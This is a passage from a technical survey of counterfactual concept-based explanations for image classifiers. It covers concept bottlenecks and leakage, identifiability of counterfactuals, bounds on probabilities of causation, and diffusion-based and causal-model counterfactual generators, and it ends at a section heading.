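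De Felice and colleagues also invented a hiring task in which a biased manager considers attractive applicants "qualified". When they fixed "qualified" at one value in their own model, the effect of "attractive" on the hiring decision fell to zero. In a standard bottleneck model, the same intervention raised that effect from 12.3% to 21.9%.

The graphs guarantee these zeros, but the zeros show less than they appear to. In both designs, each equation also depends on an embedding of the photo, which editing a concept doesn't change. If the embedding used for the hiring decision reflects how attractive the applicant looks, attractive applicants may still do better, even though switching the concept "attractive" on and off has no effect. Embeddings can hold a lot of information. When De Felice and colleagues removed some concepts from a small simulated medical dataset, the accuracy of a standard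 bottleneck fell from 71.2% to 56.0%, but their own model stayed at 70.8%. The embedding is the same kind of side channel that Espinosa Zarlenga defends.

*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) leaves the original classifier unchanged and trains a second model, a surrogate, to imitate its scores. Experts or a causal discovery algorithm supply the causal graph, which always ends at the score. Training rewards the surrogate for matching the score and predicting the concepts, and penalises background variables that depend on one another. On a warbler recognition task, the surrogate's scores were on average within about 1 percentage point of the original's, compared with 6 for a standard bottleneck trained to imitate the same classifier. But this surrogate receives the original score as an input, and a version without that input did little better than the bottleneck.

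To explain a single case, Moreira and colleagues switch a concept on or off and recompute the score. For one online purchase, "suspicious device" had the largest effect on the fraud score. They call the result a total effect, but it is a direct effect in the sense used here, because they hold all the other concepts fixed and the change does not pass through the graph. Their metrics measure how well the surrogate imitates the classifier on real inputs, but not whether the classifier would respond to a changed concept as the surrogate does. Adding a graph also does not ensure a single answer, since concept-based models can give conflicting counterfactuals, as the next section explains.

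### How much of the effect runs through the concepts that are present?

Rountree and colleagues want the concepts a model reports as present to be the ones that drive its output. Their Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net) converts the activations of a trained network into one vector per concept. The vector's length shows whether the concept is present, and its direction can show in what form. An attention layer, which computes a weighted average, then produces the output from these vectors.

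Let h(M) be the output for the concept vectors M, h(0) the output when all the vectors are zero, and Δⱼ the change from h(0) when only concept j is switched on. Training adds three main losses:

- **Necessity.** If concept j is absent, replacing its vector with one typical of its presence should not change h(M).
- **Sufficiency.** h(0) plus the sum of Δⱼ over the present concepts should equal the output an expert would give.
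- **Independence.** The sum of Δⱼ over all concepts should equal h(M) − h(0).

The "necessity" loss teaches the network to ignore absent concepts when someone adds them. "Necessity" here does not mean that the effect would disappear without its cause. A pilot may want to know how the autopilot would respond if "dive" were switched on, but the loss discourages that response.

To evaluate a model, Rountree and colleagues estimate each concept's effect on the output and report the share of the effect that comes from concepts labelled present. An even share is the share these concepts would have if every concept had the same effect.

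| Task | Concepts present | Even share | CCW-Net | CCW-Net without the causal losses | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 2 of 4 | 50% | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% (CW-Net) |
| Car racing | 1 of 3 | 33% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% (CW-Net) |
| Bird species | about 7 of 112 | about 6% | not trained | 91.3% | 41.6% (standard bottleneck) |

CW-Net, an earlier design by Kenny and colleagues, represents each concept by a single number. On aircraft control it identified the concepts almost as accurately as CCW-Net, but the concepts that were present had no more than an even share of the effect. Most of CCW-Net's advantage comes from its architecture, since CCW-Net keeps most of its score when trained without the causal losses.

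The measure detects problems that concept accuracy misses. When the researchers made 10% of the aircraft labels wrong, concept accuracy hardly changed, but the present concepts' share fell from 97.3% to 71.6% in a larger version of the model. They also added a placebo concept, which should have no effect. Without the causal losses, 98% of the effect went through the placebo, and the autopilot flew just as accurately. The losses reduced the placebo's share only to 28%.

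### Testing the measure

In the aircraft task, one plane follows another, with its nose pointing ahead of the leader ("lead pursuit") or behind it ("lag pursuit"), while climbing or diving. To score "climb", the researchers take similar moments from climbs in lead pursuit and climbs in lag pursuit, swap their "climb" vectors and measure how much the output changes. The plane is climbing in both cases, so the score reflects what else the vector encodes. With a hard bottleneck, which passes on only 0 or 1, the score would be zero for every concept.

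This additional information is leakage by Parisini and colleagues' definition. CCW-Net needs it because four yes-or-no concepts cannot specify an exact pitch and roll. Its mean squared error rose from 0.12 to 0.41 when each concept was represented by one number instead of a vector. The 94.5% therefore means that the additional information is mainly in the vectors of concepts that are present. It does not show that the presence of those concepts explains the output.

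For the birds, Rountree and colleagues used a simpler test. They set each concept in turn to "absent" and recorded how much the output changed. This test cannot detect when a model relies on a feature's absence, which is often a good reason for a classification. Suppose a model answers "canary" if a bird has a yellow belly and no crest. For a photo of a canary, setting "yellow belly" to absent changes the answer, but setting "crest" to absent changes nothing because it is already absent. The yellow belly gets 100% of the effect, although adding a crest would also have changed the answer. In any bottleneck that correctly predicts its concepts as exact zeros and ones, present concepts would get 100% of the effect, however much the model relied on absences.

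The test does reflect how far the predictions for absent concepts lie from the value that represents absence. CCW-Net's training pushes the vectors of absent concepts towards zero, and a zero vector adds nothing to the weighted average, so setting them to exactly zero changes very little by design. A standard bottleneck may predict 0.03 for an absent concept, and with about 105 absent concepts per photo, small discrepancies add up. These discrepancies might be leakage, like the goose's 0.8, or just imprecision.

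Zeroing a present concept in CCW-Net also makes the attention layer give more weight to the other concepts. Suppose two concepts each have a value of 1 and a weight of 0.5, so their weighted sum is 1. With suitable attention scores, zeroing one raises the other's weight to 0.75. The sum then falls by only 0.25, although the removed concept had contributed 0.5.

The standard bottleneck's 41.6% is also less bad than it looks next to the 50.0% for aircraft control, because only about 7 of 112 concepts are present, so each present concept has on average about 11 times the effect of an absent one. In CCW-Net the ratio is nearly 160. However, the bottleneck's concept accuracy of 97.7% makes it look better than it is, because a model that always predicted "absent" would score about 94%.

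Rountree and colleagues attribute the gap on the birds to architecture because they trained neither model with the causal losses. But they gave concept errors a weight of 1 in CCW-Net and 0.01 in the standard bottleneck, and weak concept supervision is a known cause of leakage. The network that supplies CCW-Net's activations had also seen about 80% of the test photos in training, so CCW-Net's 99.6% concept accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate it would be on new photos. A fairer comparison would weight concept errors equally in both models, test them on unseen photos, and switch absent concepts on as well as present ones off.

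## When does a counterfactual question about a concept have a single answer?

A counterfactual is easiest to answer when the network has no randomness, the input is fixed and the edit to the activations is fully specified. There are then no background variables to infer, so a researcher can simply rerun the network with the edit, as the first section explained.

Shpitser and Pearl (2012) note in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* that a method for computing counterfactuals from a fully known causal model has existed since 1994, but that complete knowledge of the model is usually unavailable. For a network with a fixed input, the code provides this complete knowledge.

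Joshi and colleagues nevertheless describe counterfactual claims about language models as "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". But their refusal example allows a researcher to say that an intervention would have caused a refusal in one particular run of the model. The two positions are compatible only if the first claim concerns more than rerunning the model, and the rest of their paper suggests two things it might concern.

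To have a single answer, a counterfactual question must specify, among other things, what stays fixed. The earlier classifier outputs "yes" if either its water activation or its reflection activation is on. Suppose the next layer computes the reflection activation from the water activation, and a researcher sets the water activation to 0 for a lake photo. If she lets the next layer recompute, the reflection activation also drops to 0 and the output is "no". If she keeps the reflection activation at its original value, the output is "yes". Both results are exact and repeatable. The question "Would the output have been 'yes' without the water activation?" has two answers only because it doesn't specify what should happen to the reflection activation. Joshi and colleagues consider it an open problem to determine when copying activations in a language model amounts to a true counterfactual.

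The other is whether the edited quantity is the concept. Adding the earlier duck vector, (1, 0.8), has a definite effect on the output for each photo, but it mixes ducks with water. More reruns would not help, because the doubt is about what the vector represents. "Largely unverifiable" therefore seems too strong for claims about activations, but reasonable for claims about concepts. (If a language model chooses its words partly at random, the random draws have to stay fixed as well.)

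### Two classifiers that agree on every photo

The harder case is when the concept changes in the world and the network stays the same. Suppose a classifier labels a photo of a smiling man "attractive", and we want to know whether it would have done so if he had not been smiling. We can't check this directly, because the photo that would have been taken does not exist.

Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, study when such questions can be answered from data. Like Bjøru and colleagues, they link a causal model of the concepts to an image and a classifier. They consider classes of models, such as all those in which the classifier takes the pixels as input. A class is "causally interpretable" for a question if any two of its models that have the same observational distribution (the joint distribution of concepts, images and outputs) also give the same answer.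 The term means that the answer is identifiable, not that people can understand the model.

Their example uses three concepts (smiling, gender and high cheekbones) and a photo of a smiling man with high cheekbones. One classifier outputs "attractive" if the person is smiling. The other responds to a background variable that determines whether the person smiles and also leaves a trace elsewhere in the image. Smiling and this variable always coincide in the data, so the classifiers agree on every photo. But if the man had not smiled, the background variable would have kept its value, so the probability of "attractive" would have been 0 for the first classifier and 1 for the second.

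Suppose that people smile in all party photos and in no others, and that all party photos show balloons. The first classifier uses the mouth and the second uses the balloons. If the man were not smiling, the balloons would still be there.

A researcher with copies of both networks could tell them apart by creating a picture of a serious man among balloons and running both on it. This test would still not settle the original question, because the balloons might not have been there if the man had not smiled. The photos would look the same if the host handed a balloon to everyone who smiled, but then a man who didn't smile would have no balloon, and the second classifier would not label him "attractive" either.

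Hwang and colleagues prove that black-box models, which compute the label from the image, are never causally interpretable for questions of this kind, whichever concept changes and however the concepts affect one another. They write the answer as a sum over possible images, where each term is the classifier's output for an image times the probability that changing the concept would have turned the photo into that image. Anyone with the network can compute the output, but the probability is a fact about the world that the data do not determine.

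### Why using concepts is not enough

A classifier that receives only the concepts can't respond to balloons. Hwang and colleagues show that it may still lack a single answer, because changing one concept can change another. Smiling lifts the cheeks, so it makes high cheekbones more likely. In their example, 60% of smiling people have high cheekbones, compared with 30% of the rest, and the classifier outputs "attractive" if a person is smiling or has high cheekbones. The following two worlds both fit these percentages:

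- **Separate chances.** Two independent random draws determine a person's cheekbones, one for when they smile and one for when they don't.
- **A shared trait.** 60% of people have a trait without which their cheekbones never look high. People with the trait have high cheekbones whenever they smile, and half of them also do when they don't.

In the first world, the man's high cheekbones when smiling are unrelated to whether he would have them without the smile, so the chance that he would still have them is 0.3. In the second, having high cheekbones when smiling means that he has the trait, so the chance is 0.5. Without the smile, the classifier's output depends only on the cheekbones, so these are also the probabilities of "attractive". The classifier and the data are the same in both worlds. If smiling and cheekbones have no hidden common cause, the answer can be anything between 0 and 0.5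 in other worlds that fit the percentages.

### Which concepts can the classifier use?

Call the changed concepts W and the concepts that the classifier uses T. A descendant of W is anything that W affects, directly or through other variables. Hwang and colleagues prove that the answer is unique if and only if

T ⊆ W ∪ ND(W)

where ND(W) is the set of concepts that are not descendants of W. The classifier can use the changed concepts and anything they don't affect, but nothing they do affect. Concepts outside W's influence would have had the same values as in the actual photo, and the question itself specifies the new values of W. Only the descendants' values are uncertain.

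When the condition holds, the answer is easy to compute:

P(Ŷ with W = w′ | x) = Σₜ P(Ŷ | w′, t without W) × P(t | x)

One model estimates the concepts t from the photo x. The concepts being changed are then set to their new values w′, and the classifier computes the output Ŷ. For example, suppose a classifier outputs "attractive" if a person is smiling or female. If a smiling man had not smiled, he would still be a man, so the output would have been "not attractive" whether or not his cheekbones had also changed.

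There is always one largest set of concepts that the classifier can use. If it has to support several questions, that set contains the concepts allowed for every one of them. In the face example, where smiling affects cheekbones and gender affects neither, the largest sets are:

| Question about the smiling man | Concepts the classifier can use |
|---|---|
| What if he had not smiled? | smiling, gender |
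| What if he had been a woman? | smiling, gender, cheekbones |
| What if his cheekbones had been lower? | smiling, gender, cheekbones |
| What if he had not smiled but his cheekbones had stayed high? | smiling, gender, cheekbones |
| All of these | smiling, gender |

The fourth question has a single answer because it specifies the values of both smiling and cheekbones. Its answer is the direct effect of smiling. Editing one concept in a bottleneck measures this kind of effect, so the criterion restricts bottleneck models only for total effects.

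The theorem also excludes any model that uses the image alongside its concepts, such as the hybrid bottlenecks in the previous section. Leakage should cause the same problem, because it lets the classifier respond to more than the named concepts.

### What the restriction costs

Adding concepts to a classifier can reduce the number of questions with unique answers but never increase it. If more questions must have unique answers, the set of usable concepts can therefore only shrink. Hwang and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between causal interpretability and accuracy. The loss in accuracy depends on how much the excluded concepts add to the prediction, which may be nothing.

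One test of the trade-off used 60,000 synthetic images of coloured digits. The concepts are whether the digit is 5 or higher, its colour, and whether a bar appears at the top. The digit affects the bar but not the colour. The label depends on all three concepts and is reversed at random 10% of the time. The classifier that used all three concepts was the most accurate and the one that used only the digit was the least accurate, with the two-concept classifiers in between. The equations that generated the data limit accuracy to 90% with all three concepts, about 85% without the bar, and about 69% with the digit alone. A classifier that supports the question "What if the digit had been different?" cannot use the bar, so its best achievable accuracy is at least 5 percentage points lower.

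For that question, the estimates matched the true answers for the two classifiers that did not use the bar, but had a large error for the three-concept classifier. The formula changes the digit and keeps the bar fixed, whereas in the simulated world changing the digit usually changes the bar too, so the error is the difference between the digit's direct effect and its total effect. When the question was about colour, which affects neither of the other concepts, the estimates were correct for all four classifiers.

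Hwang and colleagues also used the 202,599 photos in CelebA to ask whether a classifier would rate people as more attractive if they smiled. They assumed that smiling affects cheekbones and whether the mouth is open, so their classifier used only smiling and gender. Its predicted attractiveness consistently rose with a smile, while classifiers that also used cheekbones, or cheekbones and an open mouth, often showed no increase. They consider the first result more in line with common sense. But nobody knows the true answers for these photos, and the other classifiers' results may be correct for the direct effect of smiling. If high cheekbones and an open mouth account for much of a smile's appeal, adding a smile without changing them should have little effect.

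The restriction also changes which classifier the explanation is about. A new classifier that uses two concepts does not explain why an existing black-box classifier rejected a photo. For the new classifier, the counterfactual question has a single answer even though nobody has found out what the man would have looked like, because the classifier ignores everything about the face that a smile might change.

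### Narrowing the answer without fixing it

Data that do not determine a single answer may still rule out most possible answers. How many they rule out depends on the question.

The original duck classifier depends only on water. What share of the photos without ducks would have got "yes" if they had contained a duck? Shpitser and Pearl note that experiments can answer a question of this form if the concept has only two values, present and absent. With a duck in every photo, the classifier outputs "yes" for 50% of them. Photos that already had a duck and a "yes" make up 45% of the total, and their output stays the same. The other 5% must come from the half of the photos that had no duck, so 10% of the photos without ducks would have got "yes".

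An explanation usually has to take the actual output into account as well. If a photo had no duck and got "no", would a duck have changed the output to "yes"? The probability of sufficiency answers this question for a group of cases. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, define it as

PS = P(Y would be 1 if X were 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

where X is the concept and Y the output. The counterpart for cases where both are present is the probability of necessity, which is the chance that the output would have been absent without the concept. Courts face this question when they have to decide whether an exposure caused an illness.

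If there may be confounders, neither observational data nor experiments alone put any limit on PS. Together they can. Writing P(Y₁) for the share of cases with Y = 1 when everyone has the concept, Tian and Pearl derive the limits

- lower: [P(Y₁) − P(Y = 1)] / P(X = 0, Y = 0), or 0 if that is negative
- upper: [P(Y₁) − P(X = 1, Y = 1)] / P(X = 0, Y = 0), or 1 if that is larger

For the duck classifier, the lower limit is (0.5 − 0.5)/0.45 = 0 and the upper limit is (0.5 − 0.45)/0.45 = 0.11. The true proportion of duckless photos that got "no" but would have got "yes" with a duck is zero. An investigator could conclude that it is at most one in nine without looking inside the network or knowing anything about lakes.

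### The coin models

In the coin models from the first section, nothing affects both the duck and the output, so there is no confounding. Every photo then belongs to one of four types: "yes" regardless of the duck, "no" regardless, "yes" only with a duck, and "yes" only without one. Call the shares of these types a, n, w and o. An experiment reveals a + w, the rate of "yes" with ducks, and a + o, the rate without. The shares also add up to 1, which gives three equations for four unknowns. The photos that get "no" without a duck are of the second or third type, so PS = w/(n + w). Writing p₁ for the rate of "yes" with the concept and p₀ for the rate without, the limits are

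max(0, p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀) ≤ PS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/(1 − p₀)

| "Yes" with the concept | "Yes" without it | Range for PS |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 to 1 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.33 to 1 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.88 to 1 |
| 30% | 20% | 0.13 to 0.38 |

The first row describes both coin models. In model A, which ignores ducks, w and PS are both 0. In model B, where the duck reverses the output for every photo, w and o are both 0.5 and PS is 1. The experiment is therefore consistent with any PS from 0 to 1, and the two models have the lowest and highest values. Tian and Pearl's limits are sharp, which means nobody can narrow them without more data or assumptions.

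One such assumption is monotonicity, which here means that adding a duck never changes a "yes" to "no". It sets o to zero, leaving three unknowns and the unique answer PS = (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀). For the coin models this gives 0, which is correct for A, but the true value for B is 1. Tian and Pearl describe a check that can disprove monotonicity by comparing experimental with observational rates. Model B passes this check because all the rates are 50%.

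More data about each case is a safer way to narrow the range. Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, use optimisation to find the lowest and highest possible values across all the combinations of types that fit the known facts. Each additional fact rules out some combinations. The facts can concern variables that the concept does not affect, or mediators between the concept and the output. The method doesn't require a complete causal graph. In their simulations, the ranges were consistently narrower than those from earlier methods.

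In the coin models, suppose investigators notice a detail of the image file that matches the hidden coin flip N in 90% of photos, whether or not there is a duck. They can then compute the limits separately for photos with and without the detail and combine them. The range for PS shrinks to 0–0.2 for model A and 0.8–1 for model B, so the investigators can distinguish the models. If they could record N itself, each range would shrink to a single value.

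Even a fairly wide range can affect a decision. Maringgele (2025), in *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, imagines a school programme with no average effect on results, where the limits show that between 12% and 23% of students benefited. The school might then target the programme instead of scrapping it. (The lower figure requires more than a simple experiment. If the average effect is zero, an experiment alone is always compatible with nobody having benefited.)

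The simpler formula is risky for concepts whose values weren't randomly assigned. According to Sani and colleagues, the assumption that there are no unmeasured confounders fails when explanations use human-level features instead of pixels. Even a narrow range describes a group of photos, so we can't tell from a PS of 0.9 whether a particular photo is one of the 90%.

### What if the labels or the causal knowledge are wrong?

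Hwang and colleagues' method needs concept labels and a list of the descendants of whichever concept changes. As they stress, this is less than a full causal graph, and they don't have to model hidden confounders among the concepts either.

Their formula assumes that the estimated concept probabilities are accurate, and they acknowledge that any error carries over to the answer. For the classifier that outputs "attractive" for anyone smiling or female, the correct probability of "attractive" for the man without his smile is 0. If the concept predictor gives a 10% chance that he is a woman, the formula gives 0.1.

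Mistakes about descendants can cause larger errors. Suppose an analyst wrongly believes that smiling doesn't affect cheekbones, and applies the formula to the classifier that outputs "attractive" for anyone smiling or with high cheekbones. The formula removes the man's smile but keeps his high cheekbones, so it gives a probability of 1 for "attractive", and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake. The correct answer was 0.3 in one of the worlds above and 0.5 in the other, and it could not exceed 0.5 in any world without a hidden common cause.

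The opposite mistake is less serious. If she wrongly believes that smiling affects some concept, she leaves it out and may lose accuracy, but the answer for her classifier is still correct. Excluding doubtful concepts is therefore safer, although excluding every concept that a smile might affect could leave a classifier with little information.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether one concept affects another. Hwang and colleagues say that a classifier using smiling and gender can also support the question of what would have happened if the person had been a man. This is true only if gender does not affect smiling. Bjøru and colleagues' causal model includes an arrow from gender to smiling, but that arrow is doubtful. If gender does affect smiling, the classifier may use gender but not smiling if it is to support the question. The photos cannot be used to settle this, because a correlation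 between gender and smiling fits either view. A researcher could test whether smiling affects cheekbones by photographing people before and after asking them to smile, but no comparable experiment exists for gender.

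## How are counterfactual concept explanations built for image classifiers?

Most explanations that researchers call "counterfactual" are contrastive: they present a similar input that gets a different output. As Shmueli, Martens and colleagues recount in *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025), the first ones explained text classifiers. In 2014, Martens and Provost explained why a model labelled a website as adult content by listing the words whose removal would change the label. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, extended the idea to tables of data and treated it as an optimisation problem. For an input x and a desired output y′, the explanation is the input x′ that minimises

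λ · L(f(x′), y′) + D(x′, x)

L measures how far the output is from the desired one, D measures how far x′ is from x, and λ sets the balance between them. Shmueli and colleagues point out that choosing an outcome and then looking for a change reverses the usual order in causal inference, where researchers choose a change and estimate its outcome.

### One face, two answers

The earlier classifier outputs "attractive" if a person is smiling or has high cheekbones. For a photo of a smiling man with high cheekbones, a contrastive explanation gives the smallest change that flips the output, which is to remove both features, because either one is enough for "attractive". A structural counterfactual starts from a change, such as removing the smile. Without the smile, his cheekbones might have looked lower too, so removing the smile alone might have changed the output to "not attractive". The probability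 of this is 0.7 in the first of the two worlds described in the previous section and 0.5 in the second.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose another classifier outputs "attractive" only for people who smile with wide-open eyes. For a serious man with wide-open eyes, the smallest change that gets this output is to add a smile. But if he had really smiled, his eyes would probably have narrowed and the output would have stayed the same. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) criticises smallest-change explanations for this reason. Because variables affect one another, a change to one input may not correspond to anything a person could do.

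Shmueli and colleagues describe contrastive explanations as based on correlation, since a model may have learned associations that are not causal in the world. But editing a photo and running the classifier again is an intervention on the classifier's input, so the result is a causal fact about the network, though not about the person in the photo. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) still does not keep this distinction clear. It treats the classifier as a causal model, which does not cover the patient. It describes a counterfactual as a claim about what would have happened, but accepts any image that changes the classification, preferring those similar to the original.

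### Searching over concepts

If the search runs over pixels, the closest image with a different label often looks identical to the original. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* that these "adversarial examples" can satisfy both terms of the objective without changing anything a person would recognise. If the search runs over concepts instead, each change corresponds to a named concept.

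An early method of this kind comes from Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*. They wanted to explain mistakes, such as a zebra that a network labels as an African hunting dog. They start with a library of concept vectors cᵢ, learned from example pictures as in TCAV, and look for the weights wᵢ that minimise

L(t(b(x) + Σ wᵢcᵢ), y) + α Σ|wᵢ| + β‖w‖

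Here b is the network up to a late layer, t is the rest, y is the correct label and ‖w‖ is the length of the vector of weights. The penalties favour small changes to few concepts. For the zebra, a large positive weight on "stripes" means more stripes would have helped the network predict the correct label. The search cannot add a concept the image already has, remove one it lacks, or add more than the largest amount seen in the training examples.

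To test the method, Abid and colleagues trained 20 networks to recognise five animals. In each network's training photos, one animal appeared only in one setting, such as dogs in snow. They then collected misclassified photos of that animal without the setting. The missing setting was among the method's top three concepts in 95% of cases, compared with 4% for a network trained on unbiased photos. They also examined a skin-condition classifier whose training data for one type of dermatitis included 259 images of the lightest skin and only 24 of dark skin. "Dark skin type" was among the three concepts counting most against the correct label in 23 of the 24 dark-skin images that the classifier got wrong.

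The limits on the search would help when the duck classifier outputs "no" for a duck on grass. The search cannot add "duck", which is already there, so it has to add "water", the right explanation. But for a correctly labelled duck on a lake, subtracting the associational duck vector (1, 0.8) changes the activations from (1, 1) to (0, 0.2), and the output becomes "no". If the library did not contain "water", the explanation would wrongly be that the output depends on the duck. When Abid and colleagues left the true concept out of their library, the method returned concepts that resemble it or often occur with it. They consider these useful hints, but a user who does not know that a concept is missing may mistake them for the correct explanation.

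### Concepts from text

Learning concept vectors from pictures also makes the results unstable. In *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) made two vectors for each concept in Abid and colleagues' library, each from a different random sample of 30 images. The two vectors for "stripe" had a cosine similarity of 0.73, where 1 means the same direction. The two sets of vectors also gave very different concept rankings for the same output. The pictures also mixed concepts, since most pictures of grass, for example, are green.

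Their method, CounTEX, takes its vectors from CLIP, a model trained to represent images and text in a shared space. The vector for stripes is the representation of a phrase about a striped object minus that of a phrase about an object. To apply these vectors to another classifier, they train one small network, g, to translate its activations into CLIP's space and another, r, to translate them back. The search then minimises

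L(t(r(g(b(x)) + Σ wᵢvᵢ)), y) + α(Σ|wᵢ| + ‖w‖) + β · (mean squared change in CLIP's space)

where the vᵢ are the text vectors and y can be any label the user chooses. In one example, a classifier mistook a hippopotamus for a rhinoceros, and CounTEX's main suggestions were to add "water" and remove "field". When the researchers used an image editor to replace the background with water, the classifier gave the right answer. This is better evidence than the weights alone, because it tests the explanation on an actual image. Text does not guarantee clean concepts, though. CLIP learned from huge numbers of web images with text, and if those images often show ducks on water, its vector for "duck" may also include water. The researchers claim only to reduce such mixing.

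*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) introduces DeX, a successor to CounTEX that chooses concepts separately for each image. DeX explains why a classifier labels a photo private. Baia and Cavallaro found that CounTEX's explanations for such photos were repetitive and mentioned things not in the picture. In DeX, one model describes the photo and another reduces the description to tags. DeX subtracts the text vector for each combination of up to three tags from the photo's representation and checks whether the label changes to "public". It then selects up to three dissimilar explanations from those with the best trade-offs between the classifier's confidence and similarity to the original. For a photo of a driving licence, removing "license", "woman" or "issuing agency" was enough to change the label. DeX only removes concepts, so it cannot show that a photo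 is labelled private because something is absent. Removing one concept can also affect others. For example, subtracting "baby" made a photo's representation less similar to "one year old".

Other researchers turn the changed activations back into an image. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025), for example, adds or subtracts a concept vector in the latent code of a chest X-ray autoencoder, which produces images with more or less of a condition such as an enlarged heart.

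### Models that generate their own alternatives

Dominici, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a bottleneck model to propose the change itself. The model predicts concepts c and a label y, then generates a second set of concepts c′ for a different label y′. Leaving out some terms that regularise the model's internal codes, training maximises

log p(c | z) + log p(y | c) + λ log p(y′ | c′) − μ · distance(z, z′)

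where z and z′ are the codes from which the model generates the two sets of concepts. The researchers choose y′ at random during training. In their example, a knee X-ray shows bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and the model predicts grade 2 arthritis. Removing the spurs does not change the grade. Asked for grade 1, the model keeps the spurs and widens the joint space.

For 200 bird species, the proposed concepts led to the requested label 99.0% of the time, compared with 66.2% to 95.2% for four methods applied to an ordinary bottleneck after training. Generating a counterfactual took a few seconds, while the slower searches took up to a few hours. The proposed change is not guaranteed to be the smallest. The codes capture which concepts occur together in the data but not which ones cause the others, so the change is also not a structural counterfactual.

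Training a model to produce its own explanations also changes the model. In a dataset where colour correlated with the label, the causal concept effect of colour was 0.17 in an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.02 in the new model. Dominici and colleagues consider this an advantage because the new model relies less on a misleading cue. But its explanations do not apply to the ordinary model, which still relies on colour.

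### Diffusion-based editors

Most recent work edits images with diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic pictures step by step. These methods add noise to a photo until some of its details disappear, then remove the noise while using the classifier to steer the result towards the desired label. Ordinary classifiers are unreliable on noisy images, so DiME, an early method, estimates a clean image at every step. According to Oueslati and colleagues, this takes around 1,800 steps per explanation. ACE starts with an adversarial change and uses a diffusion model to turn it into a visible one. To make edits faster or more precise, *MaskDiME* (2026) confines them to regions that matter for the decision, and *FiRe* (2026) predicts clean images directly instead of editing them along the whole denoising path.

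Oueslati and colleagues place a concept bottleneck inside a diffusion model, so a user can switch on "smiling" and see the face redrawn. A mask computed during the same pass keeps the rest of the photo close to the original. On CelebA, their method changed the label at least as often as earlier methods, and its edits stayed closer to the original photo. The classifier that guides the edits is part of the generator, so the method does not need a separate classifier that can handle noise. To explain a different classifier, a user would have to run the edited photos through it.

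These editors find visible changes that flip a label, but they do not model how one attribute affects another. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026), which compares several image-editing methods, makes the same point about the existing editors it uses. It first uses structural equations to compute how a change in age would alter a person's other attributes, then edits the image to match.

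### Adding a causal model

Bjøru and colleagues combine a causal model of this kind with the classifier they want to explain. Their explanations have the form "the decision would have been different with probability p had the concept changed", which they credit to Galhotra and colleagues. Galhotra and colleagues used it for tables of data, such as loan applications. In one example, an applicant called Maeve would have had a 28% chance of approval if the purpose of her loan had been furniture. The attributes in such a table are usually the algorithm's inputs, so changing them does not require a generator. For a photo, Bjøru and colleagues calculate p in five steps:

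1. Split the photo into its concepts and the residual detail, such as the background.
2. Set the chosen concept to its new value and leave the concepts it does not affect as they are.
3. Use the causal model to find the probability of each combination of values for the concepts it does affect, given the values in the actual photo.
4. Generate an image for each combination, with the same residual detail, and run the classifier on it.
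5. Add up the probabilities of the combinations that get the other label.

In symbols, if d is a combination of values for the affected concepts, k the unaffected concepts, z′ the new value and w the residual detail, then

p = Σ P(d would be the case | actual concepts) × [h(G(z′, d, k, w)) = other label]

where G is the generator, h is the classifier, and the square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. This is the probability of sufficiency from the previous section, applied to a single photo.

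In one example, a classifier labels a photo of a woman with neither grey hair nor glasses "young". The counterfactual question is whether it would have labelled her "old" if she had been old. In the causal model, age affects both grey hair and glasses, so there are four possible combinations, each with its own generated image. The classifier labels her "old" in every image except the one with neither. The probability that it would have labelled her "old" is therefore the probability that she would have had grey hair, glasses or both if she had been old.

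The equation for grey hair shows where this probability comes from. With two sexes and two ages, there are 16 possible rules for who has grey hair. The researchers ruled out 11, including those under which people are grey only when young, and fitted the probabilities of the rest to the data:

| Rule for grey hair | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Never grey | 77.4% |
| Grey if an old man | 15.1% |
| Grey if old | 7.1% |
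| Grey if a man or old | 0.3% |
| Always grey | 0.1% |

The woman is not grey now, so the last rule cannot apply to her. Of the others, the third and fourth would make her grey in old age, so the probability that she would be grey is 7.4/99.9, or about 7%. Adding the chance that she would wear glasses brings p to 0.121.

### What different causal models permit

With the shares in the table, the structural causal model is fully specified and gives an exact answer. A partially specified model contains the arrows but not the shares. In its most general form, it allows all 16 rules and every set of shares that fits the data, so it gives a range of answers. A causal Bayesian network contains only the probability of each concept given its direct causes. This is enough to answer interventional questions, but not to infer the woman's background variables from her actual hair and glasses.

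| Causal model | Result for the woman | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 0.121 | Exact counterfactual probability |
| Partially specified | 0.121 to 0.138 | Range of counterfactual probabilities |
| Causal Bayesian network | 0.137 | Interventional probability |
| Concepts treated as independent | 0 | Direct effect of age |

The Bayesian network's figure comes from setting her age to old and resampling her hair and glasses. The resampling includes the possibility that she would wear glasses at any age, which the actual photo rules out. The last row is zero because her hair and glasses stay as they are, so the only image that counts is the one the classifier labels "young".

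The range is narrow here, but Bjøru and colleagues warn that it can extend from 0 to 1 when the actual combination of concepts is rare. Two fully specified models could then fit the same data and give opposite explanations, each with certainty. They propose expert knowledge as a remedy, but it also has to match the population in question. The researchers acknowledge that the low share of people who go grey reflects a dataset of celebrities. If 60% of old women had grey hair, the answer for this woman would be about 0.6 or more, even with the same photo and classifier.

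### Results for celebrity photos

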